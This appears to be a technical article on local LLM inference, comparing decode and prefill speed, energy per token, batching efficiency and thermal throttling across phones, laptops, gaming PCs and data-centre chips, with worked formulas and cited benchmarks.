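A model too large for main memory can keep its experts on an SSD, the fast disk inside most computers. An ordinary model gains nothing from this. A good SSD reads about 7 GB per second, so the example model would take 2.4 seconds per token. For a mixture of experts the limit is:

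Highest decode speed = disk bandwidth ÷ (expert bytes per token × share not already in memory)

Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* gives figures for GLM-5.2, whose experts take up 370 GB on disk. Each token needs about 11 GB of them. If all 11 GB came from the disk, a token would take 1.6 seconds. If 100 GB of experts fit in memory and the router used every expert equally often, the disk would supply 73% of each token's experts, and the model would generate about 0.9 tokens per second. To reach five tokens per second, 87% of each token's experts would have to be in memory.

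The method works only because real routers select some experts more often than others. Conffab's *Democratizing Frontier LLMs* describes a demonstration in which a PC with an RTX 5070 ran a 30B model with 53% of its parameters on an SSD. It started at 7 tokens per second and reached 21 as the cache filled with the experts used for the text. A change of subject would presumably slow it down again. Willison's *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (2026) describes a 48 GB MacBook Pro that ran a 397B model at 5.5 tokens per second, about the slowest output speed that is comfortable to read.

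A slow disk limits prefill less than token generation. The tokens of a long prompt together use nearly every expert, so the program can load each layer once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

Some model data are well suited to disk storage because the model reads very little of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a large table with entries for common sequences of two or three tokens, and Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports that the model reads about 2.7 kB from it per token. This is four million times less data than GLM-5.2 needs to read for its experts. *ds4*, a later edition of DwarfStar's documentation, describes a version of the Qwen model for Macs with 64 GB of memory that leaves 102 GB of this table on the SSD. Designers who want large models to run at home could therefore put more of a model's knowledge into tables, if tables prove to store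 it well.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the software decides which of the small draft model's guesses to keep by comparing the probabilities that the two models give each token. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. The text then follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

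If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft makes k guesses:

Average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being correct, give an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. The speedup is smaller, because drafting takes time and checking five positions takes longer than calculating one. PrismML's draft model for Ternary Bonsai achieved about 3.7 tokens per round on an H100, a data-centre card, but raised the speed by a factor of only 1.34, from 98 to 132 tokens per second. Each round must therefore have taken nearly three times as long as an ordinary pass. The draft model gave no speedup on Apple's chips.

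Many recent models include their own draft component, which saves loading a second model. *MTPLX* is a program that uses this component, and its developers measured a 1.6-fold speedup on a 16 GB Mac mini and a 2.24-fold speedup on an M5 Max. In *I Got 18 tok/s From a 27B Model on a MacBook*, vinoth12940 (2026) ran a 27B model of about 17 GB with its draft component on an M4 Pro, and speed rose from 7 to 18.3 tokens per second. That chip reads 273 GB per second from memory, so without speculation it could not have exceeded about 16 tokens per second.

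The gain depends on the text. DwarfStar's documentation says that predictable passages, especially code, benefit most and that others can even become slower.

### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a single table of numbers, the state, and updates it with every token:

New state = decay × old state + value × key

Output = state × query

The query is a list of numbers used to retrieve information relevant to the current token. Gated DeltaNet, the version in the example model, also removes the state's old value for a key before writing the new one. Because the state has a fixed size, old details fade or get overwritten, which is presumably why Qwen's designers kept full attention in a quarter of the layers.

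PrismML found that going from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens of context added 6.3 GB to Ternary Bonsai's memory use. Full attention in all 64 layers would have added about 25 GB, more than three times the size of the compressed model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next goes further by limiting how many earlier tokens its remaining attention layers use. Sleeping Robots found that extending the model's context from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens took about 3 GB, while a standard design would have needed 16 GB.

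Users can also quantize the cache, with less predictable results. A four-bit cache cuts the total memory PrismML's model needs for 100,000 tokens from 14.7 GB to 10.1 GB, and PrismML calls it nearly lossless. But *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models and found no precision that was safe for all of them. One Qwen model passed 69.5% of an instruction-following test normally, but only 16.8% with a six-bit cache. Models from Meta and Google kept refusing harmful requests until the cache was reduced to two bits.

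### Software written for one model and one chip

Perplexity, an AI search company, wrote a program called Lily that runs only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and only on Apple's chips. On an M5 Max it processed prompts 1.23 times as fast as MLX-LM, Apple's general-purpose software, and generated text 1.32 times as fast, Shivam reports. (Open Source For You gives 1.35 for the second figure.)

Much of the gain in prompt processing came from how Lily handles quantized parameters. General-purpose software often expands them to 16 bits, writes the result to memory and reads it back. Lily expands each small piece inside the chip just before using it, which made prompt processing up to 77% faster in one test. Lily also moves less data between steps while it generates text.

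*BaseRT*, another program for Apple's chips, generates text up to 1.35 times as fast as Apple's software, so gains of about a third may be typical, though they shrink for larger models. According to wal.sh, Apple's software is 20% to 87% faster than llama.cpp on models under 14 billion parameters, but only slightly faster at 27 billion, where memory bandwidth limits both. For the example model, better software can do little more than remove the remaining delays between memory reads.

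### Which savings multiply

The time for an answer depends on four things that these methods change separately:

Time ≈ (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per pass) × (bytes read per pass ÷ bandwidth + other time per pass)

Quantization and mixture of experts both reduce the bytes read per token, and their savings multiply. At 16 bits, with every parameter in use, a 125B model would read 250 GB per token. Using only 6 billion parameters per token cuts this by a factor of 21, and storing them at 2.8 bits cuts it by another 5.7, which leaves the 2.1 GB that Strata reads. Only quantization reduces the memory the model occupies, and the quantized model still needs 44 GB. Distillation can be combined with both because it changes the parameters' values without changing how many there are.

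Shrinking a model's parameters brings smaller gains in speed once reading memory no longer takes most of the time. On the H100, one-bit Bonsai generated 105 tokens per second and the ternary version 98, though the ternary version reads almost twice as many bytes. Maskey and colleagues saw the same effect in a single multiplication. It ran 3.7 times as fast with four-bit parameters as with 16-bit ones, close to the ideal 3.8, but one-bit parameters made it 7.6 times as fast, against an ideal of 12.8.

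Speculative decoding should speed up a mixture-of-experts model less than an ordinary model like the example. It saves time by reading the parameters once for several tokens, but different tokens may need different experts. If four tokens each chose ten of 512 experts at random, they would need about 39 different experts, almost as many as the 40 the model would read if it processed the tokens separately. The actual loss is smaller because neighbouring tokens often choose the same experts and all tokens use the same attention layers.

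Heavy quantization also reduces the benefit of speculation. Checking several guesses takes extra arithmetic, which adds little time if the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory. The processor waits less with a one- or two-bit model, which may be why PrismML's draft model gave no gain on Apple's chips, where MTPLX nearly doubled the speed of other models.

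## Measured speed and energy on local machines

Few of the tests described so far recorded the machine's power use. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, power and time together on about a million queries. They have since revised and extended the study.

### The Intelligence per Watt study

The study tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token on eight accelerators, the chips that do the AI calculations. These ranged from the M4 Max in an Apple desktop to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Half a million of the queries were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, another half million were reasoning problems, and 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. The models answered each query without any follow-up.

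Multiple-choice answers either matched the key or did not. For the reasoning problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution. Chat prompts rarely have one right answer, so GPT-4o compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Meanwhile, software read the accelerator's power draw every 50 milliseconds. The main measure is:

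Accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

At least one of the local models succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. The study also compares the best single model and local accelerator of each year. The last column here divides accuracy by accuracy per watt to recover the average power:

| Year | Model | Accelerator | Queries answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
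| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models raised accuracy by a factor of 3.1, and better hardware cut power by a factor of 1.7. On the same models, the B200, a data-centre chip, had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, had a larger advantage over the M4 Max.

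### What counts as an answered query

The 88.7% figure assumes somebody picks the right model for each query after seeing all the answers. That makes a big difference on multiple-choice questions. One of the exams offers ten options per question, so if 20 people guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains far less of their combined score than this example suggests. But a user has to choose a model before knowing the right answer, so the best single model's 71% is a better guide to what they would get at home.

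Even gpt-oss-120b is too big for most home computers. It qualifies as local in the study because it uses few parameters per token, but it has 120 billion in total and ran on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-32B, which is close in size to the example model, answered 69.5% of the queries in the study's hardware comparison, so the loss from using a smaller model may be slight. Qwen3-14B answered about 60%.

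The chat score is also weak evidence that local models match frontier models. It shows only that a local model can usually write a reply that GPT-4o rates as highly as Qwen3-235B's. gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 89% of the chat prompts and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, on only 82%, though few people would call GPT-5 the worse assistant. On the reasoning problems, which have reference solutions, GPT-5 scored 83% and the best local model 67%.

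Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that sends easy queries to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the service classified 80% of queries correctly, it would use 64% less energy than one that sent every query to Qwen3-235B. Most of that saving comes from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge, and a data centre could run those models too.

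### Problems with the power figures

In the hardware comparison, the M4 Max and the B200 have the same accuracy on any one model, so the factor of 1.4 is the ratio of their power draws. The published figures imply about 350 watts for the M4 Max and 250 for the B200. These figures are hard to believe, because the reading was supposed to cover only the graphics part of the Apple chip, and the paper elsewhere gives 145 watts as the low end of its accelerators' power range, presumably for the M4 Max. The two-year comparison implies 171 watts for the same chip, and two tables in the appendix list values between 240 and 305 watts.

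If the M4 Max actually drew 145 watts, its accuracy per watt would be 1.7 times higher than the B200's, so it is uncertain that local chips are less efficient when each chip handles one query at a time. The 1.7-fold hardware gain since 2023 is also uncertain, because at 350 watts there would have been no gain.

Readings from accelerators also leave out the rest of the machine. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server while it ran the example model. The two graphics cards used 55% to 59% of the energy. The main processors took nearly a quarter, and fans, power supplies and other parts took most of the rest. A gaming PC has a smaller processor and fewer fans, so its graphics card's share could be quite different.

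Accuracy per watt has a more basic weakness, which is that it ignores how long the answer takes. A chip that draws half the power and takes ten times as long scores better, although it uses five times the energy. This happened in the study's appendix on multi-step tasks, which used 165 questions for assistants with tools and 80 tasks at a command line. A large open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, ran in compressed form on the M4 Max and uncompressed on a server with eight H100 cards:

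| | Assistant questions, Mac | Assistant questions, server | Command-line tasks, Mac | Command-line tasks, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 14.2% | 16.4% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 305 W | 1,558 W | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time | 51.6 s | 4.7 s | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy | 15.7 kJ | 7.3 kJ | 6.6 kJ | 2.3 kJ |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The Mac had about four times the server's accuracy per watt, but it took 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy. The times seem too short for tasks with many steps, so they may cover single steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this part a sanity check.

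### How batching saves energy

These comparisons gave the data-centre hardware one query at a time, which is not how a company runs it. With batching, a chip serving 64 users loads the first block of parameters from memory and multiplies it by the current numbers for all 64. It then loads the next block and does the same. By the end of the last layer it has read the model once and produced 64 tokens, one for each user. The energy divides accordingly:

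Energy per token ≈ (shared energy per pass ÷ users) + energy each user adds

The shared part includes the energy for reading the parameters and the energy the machine draws regardless of how busy it is. Each user adds the energy for some arithmetic and for reading their own KV cache.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the power and energy used by Qwen3-8B on a B200. A single query drew 255 watts and used 6,449 joules, which works out to 25 seconds. With 64 queries at once, the chip drew 883 watts and used 548 joules per query, so the batch took about 40 seconds. Batching made each user wait a little over one and a half times as long but cut the energy per query by a factor of 12. On the same model, the M4 Max used about 15,000 joules per query, 28 times as much as the batched B200. If the M4 Max had drawn 145 watts, it would still have used 11 times as much as the batched B200.

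Luo and colleagues measured Qwen3.8 27B itself, at 16 bits per parameter, on a server with two 96 GB graphics cards. When it worked on one mathematics problem at a time, the server generated about 48 tokens per second and used 29.8 joules per token. When 16 chat requests arrived every second, it worked on up to about 20 at once and generated 1,494 tokens per second at 0.92 joules per token. The server drew roughly 1,400 watts in both cases, so generating about 30 times as many tokens per second took almost no extra power.

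Memory limits how many requests a chip can batch, because each user's cache takes up space and reasoning produces long caches. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a B200 running Qwen3 32B could hold 512 chat requests at once but only 128 reasoning requests. Energy per token was 0.15 joules for chat and 0.31 for reasoning. The reasoning answers were also 11 times as long, so each used 23 times as much energy as a chat answer.

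Prefill gains much less from batching, because it already uses each reading of the parameters for all the tokens in a prompt. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 16 simultaneous requests with one, using ten-token answers. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the prompts had 512 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.17 when they had 4,000. A data centre's advantage is therefore smallest for long prompts with short answers.

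### Joules per token at home and in data centres

In *RTX 3090 Power Limit*, jeanfbrito ran a similar model, Qwen3.6 27B, at home on a 2020 gaming card and published the script. At the normal setting, the card generated 32 tokens per second and drew about 333 watts, or 10.4 joules per token. With a 250-watt limit, it drew 247 watts and slowed by only 1%, which cut the energy to 7.8 joules per token. The card could lose some arithmetic speed with little effect on output because it spent most of its time waiting for memory. But with a 150-watt limit, speed fell to 8.3 tokens per second and energy rose to 18 joules per token.

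All the figures in this table cover the graphics cards only:

| Model | Hardware | Requests at once | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | RTX 3090 | 1 | 7.8 to 10.4 J |
| A 35B mixture of experts, 3B active | RTX 3090 | 1 | 3.4 J |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | Two-card server | 1 | 17.5 J |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | Two-card server | up to about 20 | 0.54 J |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | B200 | 128 | 0.31 J |
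| Qwen3 32B, chat | B200 | 512 | 0.15 J |

Judging by the RTX 3090 and the B200, a data centre uses 25 to 70 times less energy per token than a home PC for models of about this size. The data-centre model was slightly larger and stored its parameters at 16 bits, so the comparison if anything favours the home card. The newer RTX 5090 might use less energy than the 3090, but it would have to use 25 to 70 times less to match the B200. The 3090's energy use per token is also more than ten times the 0.68 joules that reading the example model's parameters should take in theory.

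Most of the difference comes from how busy the hardware is. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* found that an RTX 5070 Ti running an 8-billion-parameter model used 0.06 joules per token with 128 short requests at once, and 6 joules per token with four requests at a time and 32,000-token prompts. A gaming card that serves a whole office can therefore be very efficient. Someone at home would need to run many tasks in parallel to get the same benefit, and each task would need memory for its own cache.

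Figures for Apple's chips vary too much to put in the table. Javat and Kazakov found that the M3 Ultra generated up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090. But their model had only 1.5 billion parameters, far too few to make full use of the Nvidia card, and the two readings came from different software. *GreenBench* (2026) used Apple's own tool, which reported that an M4 Pro drew 0.47 watts while running language models. The study found this too low to represent the whole computer and assumed 10 watts instead. The 350 watts that another software measurement implied for the M4 Max is more than 700 times the 0.47-watt reading. Macs probably use less energy per token than gaming PCs when serving one person, but measurements at the wall socket would be much better evidence than any of these numbers.

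### Tokens per second and time to finish

Measured speeds for the example model and its predecessor are good enough for conversation. *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* (Hessling) reports 52 tokens per second from the 27B predecessor at about five bits per parameter on an RTX 5090, a little over half of what the card's memory bandwidth would allow. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports 15 to 30 tokens per second from the example model on an M5 Max laptop and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI. On the Spark, the model's built-in speculative decoding made it about 72% faster. Hosted models are faster. Willison cites 74 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for the smaller Luna.

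A speed of 20 tokens per second is acceptable to a reader, but the answer can still take a long time if the model generates many reasoning tokens first. Willison asked the model for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. With reasoning effort at its default, the highest setting, the model generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing code in 21 minutes, or 20 tokens per second. With reasoning off, it generated 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds, or 27 tokens per second. The first run took nine times as long, though the speeds were similar.

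The slow drawing was the best Willison had got from a model on a home machine, but he says it was absolutely not worth the wait. The quick one had a badly shaped frame, and the pelican's feet missed the pedal. He found the same trade-off when he asked for a web page that draws labelled boxes on a photograph. With reasoning, the page worked first time and had several features he had not requested. Without it, the boxes appeared in the wrong places. The extra reasoning was wasted on some requests. When he asked for a circle, the model reasoned for several minutes about colour schemes and produced an elaborate animation.

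He recommends starting with low effort or none. That seems right for anyone who can check the result and ask again, but it is worse advice for long unattended jobs, where Qwen's warning about failures and retries applies.

Reasoning adds to energy use almost exactly in proportion to its length. In Luo and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the example model generated 75% more tokens per problem with reasoning on (10,506) than with it off (5,991). Energy per token was practically the same in both settings, so energy per problem also rose by 75%, from 178 to 313 kilojoules.

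Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026) describes one developer's use of the example model to write software on an M2 Ultra desktop with 64 GB of memory. He found the results better than those of any local model he had used before, and between those of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, two of Anthropic's hosted models. But he estimated that some jobs took 15 to 20 times as long as they would with Sonnet. A hosted model at 74 tokens per second would be only about four times as fast as a local one at 20, so most of the delay probably came from slow prefill and extra reasoning, which he suspected he had failed to reduce.

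Some people find local models fast enough for small coding tasks. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks on an M2 Ultra or an RTX 5090 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He gives it small, mundane coding tasks and uses a stripped-down agent with short instructions. These choices reduce both the reasoning and the amount of input text the model has to process.

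### Long prompts in agent work

Processing input, called prefill, matters more than generating output when a model works as an agent, because each step sends it the conversation so far along with new files and test results. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) found that coding agents take in about 355 tokens for each one they generate, compared with fewer than ten in chat. Prefill can therefore take up much of the waiting time.

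FriendliAI published prefill times for a four-bit version of the example model on an RTX 5090, in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*:

| Prompt | Wait for the first token | Average reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,967 tokens | 0.13 s | 14,700 tokens/s |
| 61,775 tokens | 8.5 s | 7,300 tokens/s |
| 121,625 tokens | 26 s | 4,600 tokens/s |
| 242,686 tokens | 90 s | 2,700 tokens/s |

A 243,000-token prompt is about four times as long as a 62,000-token one but takes over ten times as long to read, because the full-attention layers compare every token with all the earlier ones. If the model then wrote 500 tokens at 50 per second, writing would take ten seconds. Reading the shorter prompt takes about as long as that, and reading the longer one takes nine times as long. An ordinary desktop processor would need nearly an hour to read the 62,000-token prompt, not counting the extra work for attention.

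The problem also appears with much shorter prompts on a laptop. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) timed a 4-billion-parameter model on an M3 Pro. Prefill took 2.60 seconds per request and decode took 3.39, so speeding up decode alone could make a request at most 2.3 times as fast. The wait for the first token was 24 times as long as on an A100, an older data-centre card, though the two machines ran different software.

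A computer that is slower at decode can therefore finish first. Tom's Hardware compared the M4 Max with GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, on a long-context task. The M4 Max generated more tokens per second, but GB10 processed the prompt so much faster that it finished well ahead and used less energy in total. For coding agents, a machine's prefill speed matters as much as its memory bandwidth.

Luo and colleagues also ran full agent tasks on their server, giving the example model 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, one at a time. Each repair used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours, and took about 35 minutes at the server's average power of 1,406 watts. Energy per written token was 58.4 joules, twice as much as for the mathematics problems and 63 times as much as for batched chat. These figures imply that the model wrote about 51,000 tokens per task at an overall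 rate of 24 per second, half its speed on mathematics. The other half of the time presumably went on prefill and on waiting for commands and tests to run. The cards still drew about 150 watts while they waited.

Hosted coding agents also take time to finish a request, averaging 4.3 minutes in the usage logs that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed. Those requests were probably easier than a SWE-bench repair, so the times are not directly comparable.

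Software can avoid most of the repeated reading by keeping the KV cache between steps, so the model processes only new text. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that this made the wait at later steps nearly constant, even in long conversations. Caching doesn't speed up the first prompt, which can already run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the cache has to stay in memory while the agent's tools run. Luo and colleagues suggest summarising the history to save energy. That shortens the context, but the old cache no longer matches the text, so the model must process the summary and reprocess everything after it.

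## Heat in phones, laptops and desktops

A processor does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so all the power it draws leaves as heat. A large fan can remove several hundred watts, but a sealed, handheld phone can shed only a few, which limits the speed it can sustain when generating text for more than a few minutes.

### Thermal resistance

When a machine draws constant power, it warms up until heat leaves as fast as the processor produces it. From then on:

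Temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees warmer than its surroundings a part must be to shed one watt of heat. Heat passes through the chip's packaging, the case and the air next to the case, and the resistances of these layers add up.

A phone without a fan has to shed its heat from its outer surface, which must stay cool enough to touch. Electronics Cooling's *Calculating Thermal Design Power for Mobile Consumer Electronics Part 3* (2023) gives a formula for the power such a device can draw indefinitely:

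Sustained power = heat transfer coefficient × surface area × (touch limit − room temperature) × spreading factor

The coefficient is the number of watts a square metre of surface sheds per degree above the air temperature, about 10 in still air. The spreading factor would be 1 if the whole case were at the same temperature, but it is typically between 0.5 and 0.8 because the spot above the processor reaches the touch limit while the corners are still cool.

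A large phone has a surface area of about 0.025 square metres. With a touch limit of 45 °C in a room at 25 °C, an evenly warm case would shed 10 × 0.025 × 20 = 5 watts. The spreading factor lowers this to between 2.5 and 4 watts, giving a thermal resistance of 5 to 8 degrees per watt. If the phone drew 10 watts indefinitely, the hottest part of its case would become 50 to 80 degrees warmer than the room.

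Measurements agree with the upper end of that range. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained a small model on an iPhone 17 Pro for hours, and the phone settled at 4.0 to 4.2 watts above its idle draw of 0.26 watts. This was training rather than inference, but the case sheds heat the same way in both. Sohail's *Has Smartphone Thermal Capabilities Hit A Wall* gives a higher figure of about 6 watts, but it comes from a Reddit post.

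Phone chips can draw far more than this for a short time, up to 20 or 30 watts according to Sohail, because the phone takes time to warm up. If a 200-gram phone needs about 180 joules to warm by one degree, it can draw 10 watts for roughly eight minutes before the case reaches its limit. The 10 watts given earlier for a flagship phone is therefore a short-term figure.

### Sustained power in laptops and desktops

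By the same formula, a thin laptop without a fan can shed about 13 to 20 watts, and less on a lap or a cushion, which blocks the underside. A fan helps because it carries heat away in moving air:

Heat removed = airflow × 1,200 joules per cubic metre per degree × warming of the air

A fan that moves three litres of air per second through a computer removes 72 watts of heat if the air warms by 20°C. Thinner cases leave less room for fans and metal fins, so they shed less heat or make more noise.

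A laptop's battery can limit power more than its cooling does. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a gaming laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip rated at 75 watts, which drew only 34 watts on battery.

A desktop has room for large coolers, and the one on the RTX 5090 graphics card must remove 575 watts of heat. The next limit is the household socket. An ordinary American circuit can supply about 1,400 watts continuously, and a British socket about 3,000. The room may become unpleasantly warm long before a PC draws that much. If a closed room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, a PC drawing 600 watts will eventually warm it by 12 degrees.

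### From watts to tokens per second

Highest sustained speed = sustained power ÷ energy per token

The earlier estimates for reading parameters were about 0.7 joules per token for the example model and 0.08 for a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. This table assumes that the machine has enough memory and spends all its power on reading parameters:

| Machine | Sustained power | Example model: heat limit | Example model: bandwidth limit | 3B active: heat limit | 3B active: bandwidth limit |
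|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 W | 6 tokens/s | 4.5 | 50 | 41 |
| Laptop without a fan | 15 W | 22 | 9 | 190 | 79 |
| Laptop with a fan | 70 W | 100 | 10 | 900 | 89 |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 575 W | 850 | 105 | 7,200 | 940 |

Memory bandwidth appears to be a tighter limit than heat on all three kinds of device, but only narrowly on a phone. Reading from memory at 77 GB per second takes about 3.1 watts, which leaves less than one watt for the arithmetic, the screen and everything else.

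Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a four-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and measured 0.146 joules per token, about four times what reading its parameters should take. Their power readings came from the phone's battery gauge, so the factor of four is rough. If the same factor applied to the example model, a phone could sustain only about 1.5 tokens per second, or 13 with a model that has 3 billion active parameters. A laptop without a fan would manage between five and six tokens per second with the example model, less than its bandwidth allows. Once a model fits in memory, heat therefore probably limits phones and the thinnest laptops more than bandwidth does.

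Prefill makes heat a bigger problem for phones because it needs far more arithmetic. Geyko and colleagues' iPhone used 0.04 joules per training token with a 3-billion-parameter model, and about a third of each training step was spent on the forward pass, which prefill also performs. This suggests that a model nine times as large would use 0.12 joules per prompt token. An 8,000-token prompt would then need 960 joules, which would take four minutes at 4 watts.

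Laptops with fans can usually run models as fast as their memory allows, but they can get uncomfortably hot. In *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) ran an eight-bit copy of the example model's predecessor on an M5 Max MacBook Pro at 17 to 18 tokens per second, or 32 with speculative decoding. The laptop got so hot on his knees that he photographed it with a thermal camera. Reading 28 GB of parameters 17 times a second uses only about 19 watts, so most of the heat probably came from elsewhere in the chip.

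Heat hardly limits decode on desktops. In the test described earlier, an RTX 3090 lost only 1% of its speed when its owner lowered the power limit to 250 watts. The first limit is memory capacity, because the example model doesn't fit on a 16 GB card, and the second is the price of a card with more memory. Heat becomes a problem when one PC holds several cards, since two RTX 5090s alone can draw 1,150 watts.

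### Tests of continuous use

When a chip or case gets too hot, the operating system lowers the processor's clock speed, which is known as throttling. Tummalapalli and colleagues gave three machines the same essay-writing prompt 20 times, with one second between runs. The table adds Geyko and colleagues' training test, which lasted much longer:

| Machine | Task | Approximate duration | Peak speed | Sustained speed |
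|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Inference, 1.5B model | 11 minutes | 40.5 tokens/s | 23.7 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Inference, 1.5B model | 50 minutes | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| RTX 4050 laptop, on battery | Inference, 1.5B model | 6 minutes | 139 | 132 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | Training, 3B model | 2 to 7 hours | 166 | 83 to 89 |

The iPhone 16 Pro lost 42% of its speed, mostly by the third run, about a minute into the test. The whole phone cannot have warmed up that quickly, so either the chip had reached its own temperature limit or Apple's software had slowed it early. The iPhone 17 Pro slowed more gradually, as one would expect if the case was warming up. Half of its slowdown came within six minutes, and it took over half an hour to reach its final speed.

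The Galaxy's 15% loss is closer to a best case, because Tummalapalli and colleagues kept its screen off and made it process the prompt in small pieces, which stretched prefill to 91 seconds for a 258-token prompt. With less cautious settings, the system had forced the graphics chip down to its minimum clock speed. The laptop result is also weak evidence about long sessions. Its graphics chip warmed from 55 to 70 °C, and the test was probably too short to show where the temperature would settle.

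More surface area helps keep a device cool, as the formula predicts. *Medicine on the Edge* (2025) tested medical question answering on Apple devices, and both iPads stayed in the two coolest of iOS's four thermal states.

Throttling can affect prefill much more than decode. *ThermE* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a small embedded chip at 48 °C. After prolonged throttling, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times as long, while the time for each later token rose by only 11%. Memory usually limits decode speed, but throttling still slowed decode on the iPhone 16 Pro. At its sustained speed, the phone read only about 20 GB per second, a third of what its memory can supply, so the processor had probably become the bottleneck.

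The appendix to *Intelligence per Watt* covers the same phone with larger models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report these figures for Qwen3-4B:

| Precision and machine | Accuracy | Power | Time per query | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, iPhone 16 Pro | 42.5% | 12.0 W | 92.5 s | 1,110 J |
| 8-bit, iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5% | 11.0 W | 55.2 s | 607 J |
| 4-bit, iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | 350 J |
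| 4-bit, M4 Max desktop | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 s | 840 J |

At four bits, the phone drew 9.5 watts. It used less than half the desktop's energy per query but took ten times as long. Two other small models drew 8.5 and 8.8 watts on the phone and took about half a minute per query. The appendix doesn't report speed over time, so it doesn't show directly whether the phone throttled. But 9.5 watts is more than twice the heat an iPhone can shed continuously. If the phone were limited to 4 watts and still used 350 joules per query, it could answer one question every 87 seconds, compared with one every 37 seconds in the appendix.

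I would not put much weight on the exact phone figures. Apple doesn't let apps read the chip's power, according to Tummalapalli and colleagues, and the appendix doesn't explain where its power readings came from. A 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits also needs about 8 GB of memory, which is all the phone has.

Pausing lets a phone cool down but does not increase the amount of work it completes. Geyko and colleagues tried pausing for one or three seconds after each training step, or for two minutes after every ten minutes. With these schedules, the phone completed 8% to 22% fewer steps per hour than with continuous training. After a full stop, it regained 95% of its lost speed within about six minutes. Someone who asks occasional short questions may therefore never notice throttling, while an agent left running will run at the lower speed almost the whole time.

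*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on phones, warns that throttling can increase total energy use because each answer takes longer. But the Galaxy's last run was the slowest of its 20 and used the least energy per token, 0.128 joules. The processor had slowed down, and chips usually need less voltage at lower speeds. With the screen on, the energy it uses during the longer wait could cancel that saving.

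### Why faster clocks and stacked chips run hot

Engineers used to make chips faster without making them hotter:

Switching power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

With each generation, chipmakers shrank a transistor's length and width by 30%, which halved its area. Capacitance and voltage also fell by 30%, and clock speed rose by 40%. Each transistor then used half the power, so power per square centimetre stayed the same. By the mid-2000s, lowering the voltage further had become impractical, as TechSpot explains. If the other changes continue but voltage stays constant, heat per unit area doubles with each generation.

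Raising the clock speed of an existing chip usually requires more voltage. If both rise by 20%, power rises by 73%. The RTX 5090 already produces up to 575 watts of heat, mostly in a chip of about 7.5 square centimetres. Its heat per unit area is roughly ten times that of a cooker's hot plate.

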